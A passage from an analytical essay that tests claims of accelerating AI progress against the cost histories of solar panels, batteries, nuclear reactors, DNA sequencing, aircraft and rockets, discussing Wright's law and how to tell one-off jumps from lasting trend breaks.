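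Even with this evidence, economists argued for a long time. Intel's list prices had stopped falling as they normally did by the mid-2000s, but Byrne, Oliner and Sichel didn't raise the possibility of a large error until 2013, and economists were still revising the record ten years later. AI's speed-up dates only from 2024, so disagreement about its size is not evidence that it didn't happen.

The chip record also suggests how large an acceleration to expect. For two decades, faster manufacturing cycles, helped by a growing research effort, made chip density double about 1.5 times as often. Intel's cycle then lengthened to about two and a half years. A lasting doubling of AI's pace would be a bigger change. The wartime switch from mechanical to electronic computing was far bigger than either, but it replaced one kind of machine with another. How much that precedent matters for AI depends on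 whether reasoning models are a comparable change or a faster way of improving the same technology.

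## What do solar panels and batteries show?

Most solar panels use silicon, as computer chips do, and they have also been getting cheaper for decades. But the usual explanation is that the pace of their progress depends on how fast production grows, so progress can speed up simply because production starts growing faster.

### From growth to falling costs

This link is Wright's law, also known as the experience curve. If X is cumulative production, meaning everything the industry has ever made, the cost of a unit is

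C = aX^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b is how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For solar modules, the finished panels, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, cite a fall of about 20% per doubling since the 1970s. So 2^(−b) is 0.8, and b is about 0.32.

Taking logarithms gives ln C = ln a − b ln X. If X grows at a rate g, then ln X rises by g each year and ln C falls by b × g. At g = 20%, cost falls by about 6% a year, and at g = 40% by about 13%. These rates are continuously compounded. If growth is measured from one year to the next, the falls are 5.7% and 10.3%. Either way, doubling the growth rate makes cost fall roughly twice as fast, even though each doubling of X still cuts cost by only 20%.

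If an industry always grows by 40% a year, its costs fall by a constant percentage each year, which is steady progress. Costs fall faster only if growth rises. Suppose yearly output has long grown by 20% a year, then starts growing by 40%. Cumulative output includes all the old production, so its growth reaches 30% only after nearly three years and 35% after five, and the fall in costs speeds up gradually too.

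A straight experience curve doesn't prove that production causes the savings. Suppose outside inventions cut costs by 10% a year whatever the industry does, while cumulative production grows by 40% a year. A chart of cost against production would show a 19.5% fall per doubling, almost exactly the figure for solar. Cheaper panels also sell better, so falling costs may drive production. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) accept in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that experience doesn't directly lower costs, and treat it as a stand-in for the effort and research that do.

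### Fifty years of solar prices

In 1976 a watt of solar capacity cost $106 and the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*. By 2019 a watt cost $0.38 and total capacity was 578,553 megawatts. Capacity grew by an average of 40% a year, doubling about 21 times, and the price fell by an average of 24% with each doubling.

Prices fell fastest at the start, by very roughly a quarter a year in the late 1970s, when the industry was small enough to double its total output quickly. The table covers the years since then. The first two rows use costs that Kavlak and colleagues collected, which were $29.07 a watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. The third uses a figure from Way and colleagues. The last comes from a blog post, *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* (2026), in which Volewica reads the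 2024 price off an Our World in Data chart as 70% of the 2020 price.

| Period | What got cheaper | Fall per year | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2001 | Making a module | 8.9% | 10% |
| 2001–12 | Making a module | 11.4% | 13% |
| 2010–20 | A whole solar installation | 15% | 18% |
| 2020–24 | Buying a module | 8.5% | 9% |

The second row doesn't show that module prices stopped falling when silicon prices surged between 2005 and 2008. Solar manufacturers had mostly used silicon wafers that chipmakers rejected, but around 2006 their demand for purified silicon overtook the chip industry's. Silicon producers then expanded quickly, the shortage ended, and module prices dropped steeply.

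A pause followed by a catch-up can look like an acceleration. Suppose prices are on course to fall 10% a year, but a shortage holds them flat for four years. To return to the old trend over the next four years, they have to fall 19% a year. A chart that starts in the shortage would show progress at about twice the usual pace, although the long-run trend hadn't changed.

Peter McCluskey of Bayesian Investor used Swanson's law, which is Wright's law applied to solar modules, and found only weak signs of a shift around 2007. Swanson's law is poorly suited to this question because a chart of price against cumulative production has no time axis. If production grows faster, the points move down the line more quickly, but the line looks the same.

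Solar costs plotted against time support him anyway. Measured in logarithms, they fell about 1.3 times as fast in 2001–12 as in the previous two decades. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors, with solar's volatility of about 0.15, a forecast made in 2001 from 21 years of data would have a standard error of 0.61 log units by 2012. The actual cost was 0.30 units below the old trend, or half a standard error. The speed-up may have been real, but these figures alone can't establish that.

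The best-known series of yearly solar panel prices changes sources shortly before and after the supposed break in 2007. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources, switching to the second in 2004 and to the third, which covers modules sold in Europe, in 2010. A difference between sources could therefore look like a change in how fast prices fell.

The 2010s look faster still, at about 1.7 times the pace of 1980–2001. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cost of a whole installation includes wiring, labour and equipment as well as modules. Module prices fell more slowly after 2020, partly because they rose for a time during and after the pandemic.

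Slower growth in solar energy may also have contributed to the slower fall in prices. According to Way and colleagues, it had grown by an average of 44% a year over three decades. Volewica puts solar's share of world electricity at 3.2% in 2020 and 8.7% in 2025, an increase of 22% a year. If cumulative production grew at about that rate, Wright's law implies that prices should have fallen by 6 to 7.5% a year, fairly close to the actual 8.5%. Extending the long-run price trend would have predicted a fall of about 12% a year. This favours Wright's law, but four years that include a pandemic are weak evidence.

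Whole installations have also kept getting cheaper. Large solar plants cost an average of $691 per kilowatt in 2024, down from $5,283 in 2010, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, a news report on figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency. The agency expected the average to fall to $599 in 2025.

### What made panels cheaper

To find out why solar modules became cheaper, Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for a module's cost that includes silicon, other materials, and expenses such as labour and electricity that depend on factory size. They then calculated how much of the fall in cost came from each change. Changing one part at a time would give inconsistent answers because the savings multiply. For example, a more efficient panel saves more per watt if its materials are expensive.

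They solved this by multiplying the logarithm of each improvement by an average of the costs it affects. Between 1980 and 2001, module efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, which lowered every cost per watt. The average of those costs was about $12.30, and $12.30 × ln(13/8) is about $6, so efficiency accounts for 24% of that period's $25 fall.

After 2001, bigger factories became the largest single cause of the fall in module costs. A typical factory could make 13 megawatts of modules a year in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. Factory growth accounts for 36% of the fall in cost after 2001, compared with 8% in the earlier period, while efficiency's share dropped to 12%.

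The researchers also grouped these changes by the kind of activity behind them. Their figures for 1980–2001 add up to about 61% of the savings from research and development and 19% from economies of scale, compared with about 43% and 47% for 2001–12. Learning by doing, meaning small improvements from routine factory work, contributed only 7% in each period. So the "experience" in Wright's law is mostly research and development and economies of scale, which a growing market pays for.

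The same researchers estimate that government policies that created demand for solar power contributed about 60% of the savings from 1980 to 2012. That figure assumes that companies' own research produced half of the savings from research. If it had produced none, the policies' share would still be about a third, through larger factories and learning by doing. This supports J. Storrs Hall's argument better than the railway did, because it shows how money led to cheaper products. But the total speed-up it can explain is modest, and prices later went back to falling at roughly their earlier rate.

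### Batteries, and forecasts that expected a slowdown

Lithium-ion batteries have improved faster than solar modules. The average price of a battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, who heads transport research at the energy analysts BloombergNEF. The price therefore fell 16% a year on average, an improvement rate of 19%.

The yearly fall in battery pack prices varies widely. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports that prices fell 20% in 2024, from $139 to $115, and 8% in 2025. (The dollar figures imply falls of 17% and 6%, probably because the survey adjusts earlier prices for inflation.) EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reports the survey's forecast of a fall of just 3% in 2026, to $105. Someone who looked only at 2024 might have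 concluded that progress was accelerating.

Shrinking profit margins can lower battery prices, as they did for chips. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest drop partly to a surplus of factories and intense competition, and partly to a cheaper chemistry based on iron and phosphate. Manufacturers can make that switch only once, and they can't cut margins indefinitely.

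For decades, though, forecasters more often underestimated these trends. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010–20, made by nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The average projected decline in the cost of an installation was 2.6% a year, and every projected decline was below 6%. The actual decline was 15% a year. Over a decade, the cost falls by 23% at the average projected rate and by 80% at the actual rate.

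Many of the models included Wright's law, but the modellers limited its effect. Without limits, cheaper panels lead to more installations in the model, which make panels cheaper again, until installation is faster than seems possible. To prevent this, the teams capped the rate of installation or set a minimum cost. Real costs repeatedly fell below the minimum.

Module costs had fallen by 8.9% a year from 1980 to 2001, and anyone who had extended that trend would have forecast a saving of 61% over the decade. By this rough comparison, only about half of the gap between 2.6% and 15% arose because solar progress sped up. The other half arose because the modellers had expected a long-running trend to weaken.

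### Nuclear power went the other way

Solar power's recent growth resembles that of nuclear power in the 1970s, but building more reactors didn't make them cheaper. France should have been a good test, because it built 58 similar reactors for one state-owned utility under stable regulations. *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (Grubler, 2009) estimated that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after adjusting for inflation.

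He had to infer this, because the utility hadn't published the cost of each reactor. He divided its construction spending for each year among the reactors then being built, assuming that spending on each one rises to a peak and then declines. He tried 24 versions of the calculation, and the increase ranged from threefold to just over fourfold. He blamed larger and more complicated designs for the increase, especially an all-French one at the end of the programme. The first series took 63 months per reactor to build, and the last took 126.

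In 2012 the French audit office published actual construction costs. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used them to calculate an average increase of 3.76% a year, compared with 8.97% when the same calculation used Grubler's estimates. The most expensive pair of reactors in the data cost only about twice as much per megawatt as the cheapest. The paper also found some evidence that costs fell as the utility repeated the same design, but this is uncertain because the reactors got bigger as the utility gained experience, and ordinary regression couldn't separate the two effects.

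Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) disputed the new figures in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They argued that the auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs and another €10 billion of interest. Missing costs change the trend only if they fell more heavily on some reactors than on others. This seems likely for interest, since the later reactors took twice as long to build.

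Their reply was mainly aimed at *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus 2016), which used the French audit data in a study of 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear costs don't inevitably rise. (This is Ted Nordhaus, not the Yale economist who measured the cost of computing.) Koomey and colleagues objected that costs in the modern era had fallen only in South Korea, where the figures came from the country's own utility and nobody had independently audited them. *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip 2017) answered that the critics had confused rising costs with overruns against early estimates.

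Later evidence supports a position between the two. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France, but in China they halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. China used more domestic parts, kept its regulations stable and finished reactors in five or six years. France's newest reactor cost far more than its old ones. In a later note, Liu and colleagues cite French auditors who put the recent cost at over $10 a watt.

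Wright's law seems to need many repetitions of nearly the same product. A typical solar factory in 2012 made over three million modules a year. France built its 58 nuclear reactors at 19 sites over three decades, in six designs, and each change of design gave the builders new problems.

### What would AI count?

Computing capacity is the part of AI most like solar power, because factories make AI chips in large numbers and buyers are paying for rapid growth. Wright's law may well describe the cost of these chips. But at solar's rate of a 20% saving per doubling, cumulative production would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year to explain the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured. If production grew more slowly, costs would also fall more slowly.

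AI companies also sell tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so one could plot the price of a token against the total number sold. But tokens from a stronger model can be worth much more, unlike watts, which are the same product whether the panel is new or from 1976. The price series for a given test score solves part of this problem by holding quality fixed. However, nobody outside the companies knows how many tokens of each quality they have sold, so the experience curve would lack reliable data for its horizontal axis.

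The capability of the best models has no obvious unit of production. A developer trains a leading model once and can then copy it almost for free, so a billion more uses don't give its engineers the practice that solar engineers would get from making a billion more panels. If the unit is the trained model, the industry has made few of them, and each is usually larger than the last and partly redesigned, which makes them more like France's reactors than like solar panels. The comparison with reactors is also limited, because a new model can do things the old one couldn't, while a new reactor still makes the same electricity. Solar's history therefore gives some reason to expect that a construction boom will make existing AI abilities get cheaper faster, but very little reason to expect the best models to improve faster.

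## What does DNA sequencing show?

DNA sequencing means working out the order of the chemical units, called bases, in a piece of DNA. Its cost fell fairly steadily until 2007 and then about four times as fast for four years. Laboratories had switched to a new kind of machine, which is an unusually clear cause for the speedup. The faster pace didn't last, but it took years of further data to show that.

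### The cost of a genome

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government agency, collected costs from the large sequencing centres it funded. Its best-known series runs from 2001 to 2022 and estimates the cost of sequencing a genome the size of a human's, about three billion bases. The table's figures come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, except for the last one, $525, which comes from Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's chapter shows $562 instead, but in a misaligned table.

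| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Improvement rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001–Oct 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 53% | 20 months |
| Oct 2007–Oct 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 451% | 5 months |
| Oct 2011–April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 19% | 4 years |
| April–Oct 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 3.4-fold in six months | – |
| Oct 2015–May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 14% | 5.3 years |

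Before 2008, sequencing was already improving slightly faster than Moore's law (41% a year). But the early rate depends on the starting date. The cost halved between October 2003 and April 2004, around the time NHGRI stopped including technology development in the costs it tracked, so part of that drop may reflect the accounting change. From April 2004 to October 2007, sequencing improved only 35% a year. The rate over the next four years was nearly six times as high.

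### Reading millions of fragments at once

No machine can read a whole human genome in one piece, so laboratories break the DNA into fragments, read those, and use a computer to put them in order. Until 2007, NHGRI's centres used Sanger sequencing. This method makes many copies of a fragment that stop at different bases, sorts the copies by length in a very thin tube called a capillary, and identifies the last base of each copy. Each capillary handles one fragment at a time, and a leading machine with 96 capillaries read about 2.8 million bases a day. Perkel calculated in *My Own Private Genome* that, at that rate, reading both sets of his chromosomes would take nearly six years.

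The new machines fix millions of fragments to a surface or in tiny wells, add bases to all of them at once, and record which base joins each fragment. By 2010, one maker, 454 Life Sciences, claimed its machine could read 100 million bases in a working day, according to Physics Today's *IPF 2010* (2010). That is about 36 times the daily output of the Sanger machine.

The new machines' fragments were shorter, typically 75 to 150 bases instead of 500 to 600. A short fragment is harder to place because it may match several parts of the genome. Laboratories producing the cheap genomes made up for this by reading each base about 30 times on average instead of six, and by using the first human genome sequence, which had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as a guide.

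The switch from Sanger machines produced only part of the gain. Cost per genome fell 5.3-fold between October 2007 and April 2008, then another 175-fold over the next three and a half years, about 3.5 times the pace before the switch. The new design probably had more room for improvement, because makers could pack more fragments into a run and read further along each one, while a Sanger machine needed another capillary for every extra fragment it read at once.

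Higher spending at the centres doesn't explain the speed-up. NHGRI's budget for them was about $123 million in 2008 and $110 million in 2011, well below its peak of $199 million in 2002. These budgets don't cover all the inputs, because companies and separate research grants paid to develop the machines, but they do show that costs can fall very quickly while the main public buyer spends less.

The second sudden drop, in 2015, came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a system that ran many machines side by side with largely the same chemistry as before. Illumina released it in early 2014, more than a year before it showed up in NHGRI's costs.

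The 2008 speed-up may also have begun earlier than the series suggests. Physics Today reports that sequencing James Watson's genome cost $1 million to $2 million in 2007, when NHGRI's series still showed $7 million to $9 million. NHGRI began using data from the new machines only in January 2008, so the sharp bend in the chart partly reflects when it switched.

### What the measure leaves out

For most of the period, NHGRI's centres were sequencing few whole human genomes. NHGRI calculated the cost of one from the cost of reading a million bases of any DNA:

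cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a million bases fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15. The cost of a genome fell only 5.3-fold, because NHGRI raised its assumed coverage (the average number of times the machine reads each base) from 6 to 30. Over the four years to October 2011, progress was about five times as fast as before when measured per base, and four times as fast per genome. The per-genome figure is better for someone who wants a genome, but it depends on NHGRI's judgement that 30 short readings are about as useful as six long ones.

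The series includes labour, chemicals, overheads and a share of the cost of the machines. It leaves out quality checks, the development of new methods, and most data analysis, such as assembling the fragments and interpreting the results. These omissions matter more as sequencing gets cheaper. If the missing work cost $2,000 per genome throughout, including it would reduce the 923-fold improvement between October 2007 and October 2011 only to 734-fold, but it would reduce the roughly 15-fold improvement between October 2011 and 2022 to less than fourfold.

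The centres' costs also include their suppliers' profits. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that Illumina's machines quickly dominated production, and NHGRI stopped tracking two rival systems at the start of 2013. Weak competition could therefore explain some of the slowdown after 2011, much as Intel's pricing affected the record for computer chips. Showing this would require data on Illumina's production costs, which the NHGRI series doesn't include.

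### Since 2022

Later figures are mostly claims by the companies that sell the machines. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) lists $200 per genome for Illumina, $100 for Ultima Genomics, and under $100 for Complete Genomics' own largest machine. San Diegomics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform* reports newer claims of $80 for Ultima and $100 for a machine that Element Biosciences planned to launch in the second half of 2026.

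Sequencing companies' advertised prices leave out some of the costs that NHGRI counts. Illumina advertised a $1,000 genome in 2014, but NHGRI's figure didn't fall below $1,000 until 2019. Complete Genomics explains that the advertised figure covered only the chemicals used in sequencing. Comparing Illumina's advertised $1,000 in early 2014 with Ultima's advertised $80 in early 2026 gives an improvement rate of 23% a year, less than half the pace before 2008. Comparing NHGRI's $525 in May 2022 with Ultima's $80 would give about 65% a year, which could be mistaken for a new acceleration.

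Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single cost curve will ever replace the old one, because laboratories now buy different products. Machines that read much longer fragments cost more per genome, but their data make it easier to assemble a genome without a reference genome. Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update* reports that Oxford Nanopore, which makes such machines, is aiming for about $345 per genome. A series that follows only the cheapest genome would miss any progress in long-read sequencing.

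### The lesson of the Human Genome Project

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has often used an earlier part of this history, the Human Genome Project, to argue that technological progress accelerates. This international project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced the first human genome sequence. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, Kurzweil wrote that halfway through the project's planned 15 years, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome. But the data was doubling every year, and seven more doublings would take 1% past 100%. J. Storrs Hall repeated the example in *The coming AI phase change* and called it a dramatic acceleration "in terms of a naive figure of merit".

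By Kurzweil's own numbers, progress did not accelerate, because doubling every year is a constant improvement rate of 100%. The completed share goes from 1% to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64%, so the project is less than a third finished with under two years to go. Progress looks sudden only because a steady exponential is plotted as a percentage of a fixed goal.

The real project didn't follow such a smooth curve. According to NHGRI, researchers had finished a draft covering about 90% of the genome by June 2000, roughly ten years after the start. By contrast, the Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reports a version of Kurzweil's argument in which the project was 2% complete after ten years. The researchers mapped the genome first, then produced the draft in 15 months, beginning in April 1999. A project that leaves most of its sequencing until late will show a surge in the percentage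 completed even if the technology never improves.

Rising budgets also helped. NHGRI's funding for its sequencing centres grew from $23.3 million in 1996 to $199.3 million in 2002, or 43% a year. If the data really doubled every year, that budget growth would leave only about 40% a year to come from cheaper sequencing, which is close to Moore's law. This calculation is rough because other countries and charities also paid for the work. Still, the example is much more useful as a warning about percentages than as evidence of acceleration. The large acceleration in sequencing came about five years after the project ended.

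### A jump, a burst or a lasting break

A new method can cause a one-off jump, after which progress continues at its old rate; a temporary burst, in which the rate stays high for several years and then drops; or a lasting trend break, in which the rate stays high. These can look the same at first.

One way to separate them is to extend the old trend and calculate how far ahead of it the technology is. For sequencing, the lead is

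lead = C₀e^(−rt) / C(t)

where C₀ is the cost in October 2007, r is the old rate of decline (0.426 a year in log units), t is the number of years since then, and C(t) is the actual cost. After a jump, the lead stays constant. In a burst, it grows for a while and then levels off or shrinks. After a lasting break, it keeps growing.

| Date | Cost per genome | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|
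| Oct 2008 | $342,502 | 14-fold |
| Oct 2009 | $70,333 | 43-fold |
| Oct 2010 | $29,092 | 69-fold |
| Oct 2011 | $7,743 | 168-fold |
| Oct 2012 | $6,618 | 129-fold |
| Oct 2014 | $5,731 | 63-fold |
| Oct 2015 | $1,245 | 190-fold |
| May 2022 | $525 | 27-fold |

After one year, the data fitted all three possibilities. In the second year, the cost fell nearly fivefold, which ruled out a single jump. In October 2010, after a talk by an Illumina employee, the Physics Today writer saw "no signs of abating", although NHGRI's cost had fallen by only 8% over the previous six months. The burst continued after that pause, and the cost fell almost fourfold over the next year.

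The longer slowdown began in late 2011, but it would have been hard to tell from another pause until about the end of 2013, six years after the last Sanger figures. Costs then fell enough in 2015 to push the lead over the old trend above its 2011 level, and the improvement rate from October 2011 to October 2015 averaged 58%, close to the rate before the burst. It became clear only in the following years that progress was slower than in the Sanger era. The burst did not permanently speed up progress, though genomes in 2022 were still far cheaper than they would have been under the old trend.

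To settle the question, an observer would have needed time, a measure that stayed comparable when the machines changed, several years of data from before the change, and a rate calculated from data after the new machines arrived, so that the initial drop didn't inflate it. Production data from the makers would also have helped show whether the slowdown came from the technology or its pricing.

AI's closest equivalent is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, which coincided with a nine-month jump and a steeper trend on Epoch AI's index. The change in sequencing was much bigger, equal to nearly four years of progress at the old rate in the first six months. But AI is now at about the stage sequencing had reached in late 2009, when there is fairly good evidence against a single jump but a burst can't yet be told apart from a lasting break. If that takes as long for AI as it did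 for sequencing, the difference would be clear around 2030, though one industry is a poor basis for a timetable.

Researchers might find out sooner by checking how much further the new method can be scaled up. For sequencing, that meant asking how many more fragments a machine could read at once. The equivalent question for reasoning models is how much more developers can raise the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning.

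## Did aircraft, rockets and driverless cars speed up when money and industry arrived?

Sequencing sped up because laboratories changed their machines, but J. Storrs Hall expected AI to speed up because money and companies were arriving. Aircraft, rockets and driverless cars all attracted money and companies at some point, though governments paid for much of the development of each.

Hall argued in *The coming AI phase change* that the hard part of inventing the aeroplane was identifying the problem. Many people could build a machine with enough lift to take off. The Wright brothers, who made bicycles, realised that the pilot also had to balance and steer it. Other builders soon used hinged flaps instead of twisting the wings as the Wrights did, but by then everyone knew what to work on. Hall estimated that almost nothing was spent on aviation before 1910, and thought that capabilities grew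 exponentially from the boom of the 1920s until the 1960s. He expected something similar in AI, partly because academics had been too short of money to buy enough computing power, and had written ingenious programs that broke easily.

Hall quotes Robin Hanson's objection that most innovation doesn't come from formal research, and that advances in one field depend on advances in others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a further reason for diminishing returns. A company that doubles everything in its factory can make twice as many goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and making it a second time adds almost nothing. The improvement rate should rise after the money arrives if Hall is right, but it can hardly change despite an enormous rise in spending if Hanson is.

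### Faster and farther

The table gives the top speed of piloted aircraft, leaving out rocket planes and unofficial wartime flights, and the longest flight without refuelling.

| Period | Top speed (mph) | Improvement rate | Longest flight (miles) | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–08 | 38 to 40 | 2% | 24 to 77 | 43% |
| 1908–13 | 40 to 127 | 26% | 77 to 635 | 55% |
| 1913–39 | 127 to 469 | 5% | 635 to 8,038 | 10% |
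| 1939–65 | 469 to 2,070 | 6% | 8,038 to 12,532 | 2% |
| 1965–2006 | 2,070 to 2,193 | 0.1% | 12,532 to 25,766 | 2% |

Top speed doesn't clearly support Hall, because French aircraft seem to have improved as fast before the boom as during it. The records set in France rose from 26 mph in November 1906 to 40 mph in October 1908, which is 26% a year, although two years of records are thin evidence. Top speed also improved by 26% a year in the five years after Wilbur Wright began flying in public in France in August 1908. The earlier rate looks like only 2% a year if the Wrights' aircraft of 1905 is compared with a French one of 1908, but the Wrights had stopped flying for most of that time and builders in France were still catching up. Flight distance did grow faster during the boom, but it had already been growing by 43% a year.

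The First World War brought far more money into aviation than the demonstrations had, yet the speed record rose by only about 6% a year between September 1913 and December 1920. Much of the wartime money paid for large numbers of aircraft instead of faster ones. During the Second World War, the official record rose by about 4% a year from 1939 to 1945, roughly the same as in the sixteen years before. But the official record leaves out a secret German rocket plane that reached 624 mph in 1941, and the war also produced the first jet fighters, which made later records possible.

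A clearer speed-up came in the 1950s. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds one large jump, equal to 19 years of earlier progress, in March 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph. It also reports that the record had been growing by 16 mph a year, then grew about eight times as fast, by 129 mph a year, until 1965.

Most of that increase disappears in percentage terms. The record improved by an average of 7.4% a year from 1906 to 1955 and by 10% a year from 1955 to 1965, but the later rate is only 6.8% without the jump itself. Progress had averaged just 3.6% a year since the early 1920s, though, and compared with those three decades the 1950s do look like an acceleration. Including rocket planes changes the answer again, because an American one had reached 1,650 mph in 1953 and the Fairey Delta 2 wouldn't have set a record.

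Then aircraft almost stopped getting faster. An American SR-71 spy plane set the present record of 2,193 mph in July 1976, and Air & Space Magazine's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* noted forty years later that nobody had beaten it. *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015) shows that airliners' cruising speed rose sharply with the first jets in the 1950s and has been fairly stable since. Designers have worked on range and fuel consumption instead, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Commercial Aircrafts*.

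### Cheaper and safer

Passengers also care about fares, and the cost of flying kept falling long after speeds had levelled off. Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, calculated the cost of flying one seat, occupied or empty, for one mile. In 1954 dollars, it fell from 13.4 cents for a Fokker of 1928 to 0.93 cents for a DC-8 of 1968, so the number of seat-miles per dollar rose by an average of 6.9% a year.

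The next table splits this period using Mowery's figures, which appear to be in the same dollars. Its last row comes from *Declines in unit cost and yield expected to continue in 2023* (2023), a note by IATA, the airlines' trade association. IATA divides all of an airline's costs by the weight its aircraft could carry, so this rate is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Period | Cost of capacity | Improvement rate |
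|---|---|---|
| 1928–33 | 13.4 to 7.5 cents per seat-mile | 12% |
| 1933–40 | 7.5 to 3.2 cents per seat-mile | 13% |
| 1940–53 | 3.2 to 1.8 cents per seat-mile | 5% |
| 1953–65 | 1.8 to 1.15 cents per seat-mile | 4% |
| 1970–2023 | More than a fourfold fall per tonne-kilometre | About 3% |

Costs therefore kept falling, but more and more slowly. The jet was the most dramatic change in the technology, yet it hardly shows up in the cost trend. Rosenberg and colleagues were also struck by how smoothly costs fell from one generation of aircraft to the next. Their explanation was that airlines have no reason to adopt a new kind of aircraft until it beats the old kind. The Comet, a British jet of 1952, was much faster than its rivals but also much more expensive to run, and structural failures took it out of service before it could match their costs. When American jets later replaced propeller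 aircraft, the jets were already cheaper per seat-mile.

Most of the savings came from improving aircraft that already existed. Mowery describes how Douglas stretched the DC-8 from 123 seats to 251 and gave it better engines and wings, which more than halved its cost per seat-mile. These changes depended on each other, since the longer body needed more thrust and the new engines needed a different wing. This supports Hall against the researcher who told him that the driverless vehicles of 2005 had only recombined existing techniques. The savings are also an imperfect measure of technical progress, because a larger aircraft costs less per seat even with old technology. Lockheed engineers estimated that 78% of the saving from the Boeing 707 to the much larger 747 came from size and 22% from better technology.

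Safety improved faster than either speed or cost. Human Progress' *Flying Abundance* reports that deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres fell from 3,218 in 1970 to 40 in 2019, an improvement rate of 9.4% a year. Aviation appears to have stagnated for half a century if judged by speed, even though its falling death rate makes it one of the steadier successes of the period.

### Who paid for it

Aviation had private owners from the start, so it never moved from universities to companies in the way Hall describes for AI. Industry paid for only about a sixth of American aircraft research between 1945 and 1982, or $17.4 billion of about $104 billion in 1972 dollars. Mowery traces $77 billion of the total to the Department of Defense. Work on bombers, tankers and transports also helped airlines, though the military didn't intend this. Boeing based the 707 partly on a tanker it had developed for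 the Air Force, and the engines of the 747 came out of research for a military transport.

Before the war, the government helped mainly as a customer and through laboratory research. From 1925, private companies could bid to carry the mail, and the payments kept early airlines in business. At first the payments depended on weight, so an operator gained little by carrying passengers. In 1930 Congress began paying for the space available on each flight, and extra for aircraft with several engines, radio and navigation equipment. Boeing had just built a fast aircraft for mail alone, and the new rules made it a poor investment. Its next airliner, the 247 of 1933, carried ten passengers at 180 mph, up from 125 mph for the company's previous model, and cost nearly 30% less per seat-mile.

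Competition then added to the progress the subsidy had started. United Air Lines belonged to the same group as Boeing and had ordered the first 60 aircraft, so its rival TWA couldn't get any. TWA asked five other manufacturers for something better. Douglas responded with the DC-1 and DC-2, then developed the larger DC-3 for American Airlines. A public laboratory, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, had done much of the research on engine covers, retractable wheels and wings that made these aircraft possible. The fastest recorded fall in costs happened while private firms were competing for public money and using public research, so it is very hard to say how much industry contributed by itself.

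After 1938, federal regulators controlled fares and routes between states, so interstate airlines couldn't compete much on price and tried to win passengers with newer aircraft. Airlines that flew only within California escaped these controls and competed on fares. Mowery cites a study of 1946–65 in which the regulated interstate airlines introduced all but two of the more than 40 aircraft types in use. Both groups had commercial incentives, but only those of the interstate airlines rewarded adopting new technology early.

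Industry's share of funding for non-military aircraft research rose gradually from 42% in 1946 to nearly 64% in 1969, but cost per seat-mile didn't improve any faster. The cost of developing an airliner grew by nearly 20% a year between 1930 and 1970, after inflation, from about $3 million for the DC-3 to nearly $2 billion for the 747. Airliner performance, measured as seats multiplied by cruising speed, rose 20-fold from 1933 to 1970, or 8.4% a year. Each doubling of the development cost went with about 36% more performance, close to the 41% that Hanson's square-root rule would predict. The match is partly luck, since the cost of developing one aircraft is a crude measure of research effort, but the record fits Hanson's expectation of diminishing returns better than Hall's feedback loop.

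### Rockets: price, cost and reuse

Satellite launches began as government work and later moved to companies. From the 1970s to the 2000s, customers of American and European rockets usually paid more than $10,000 in today's money for each kilogram they sent into low orbit, and the price showed no clear downward trend. SpaceX, a private company founded in 2002, first launched its Falcon 9 in 2010. Two years later it advertised a launch for $54 million. The rocket could lift about 10.4 tonnes, so a full load cost roughly $5,200 per kilogram. By 2016 the advertised price had risen to $62 million, but a more powerful version could lift up to 22.8 tonnes, so a full load cost about $2,700 per kilogram.

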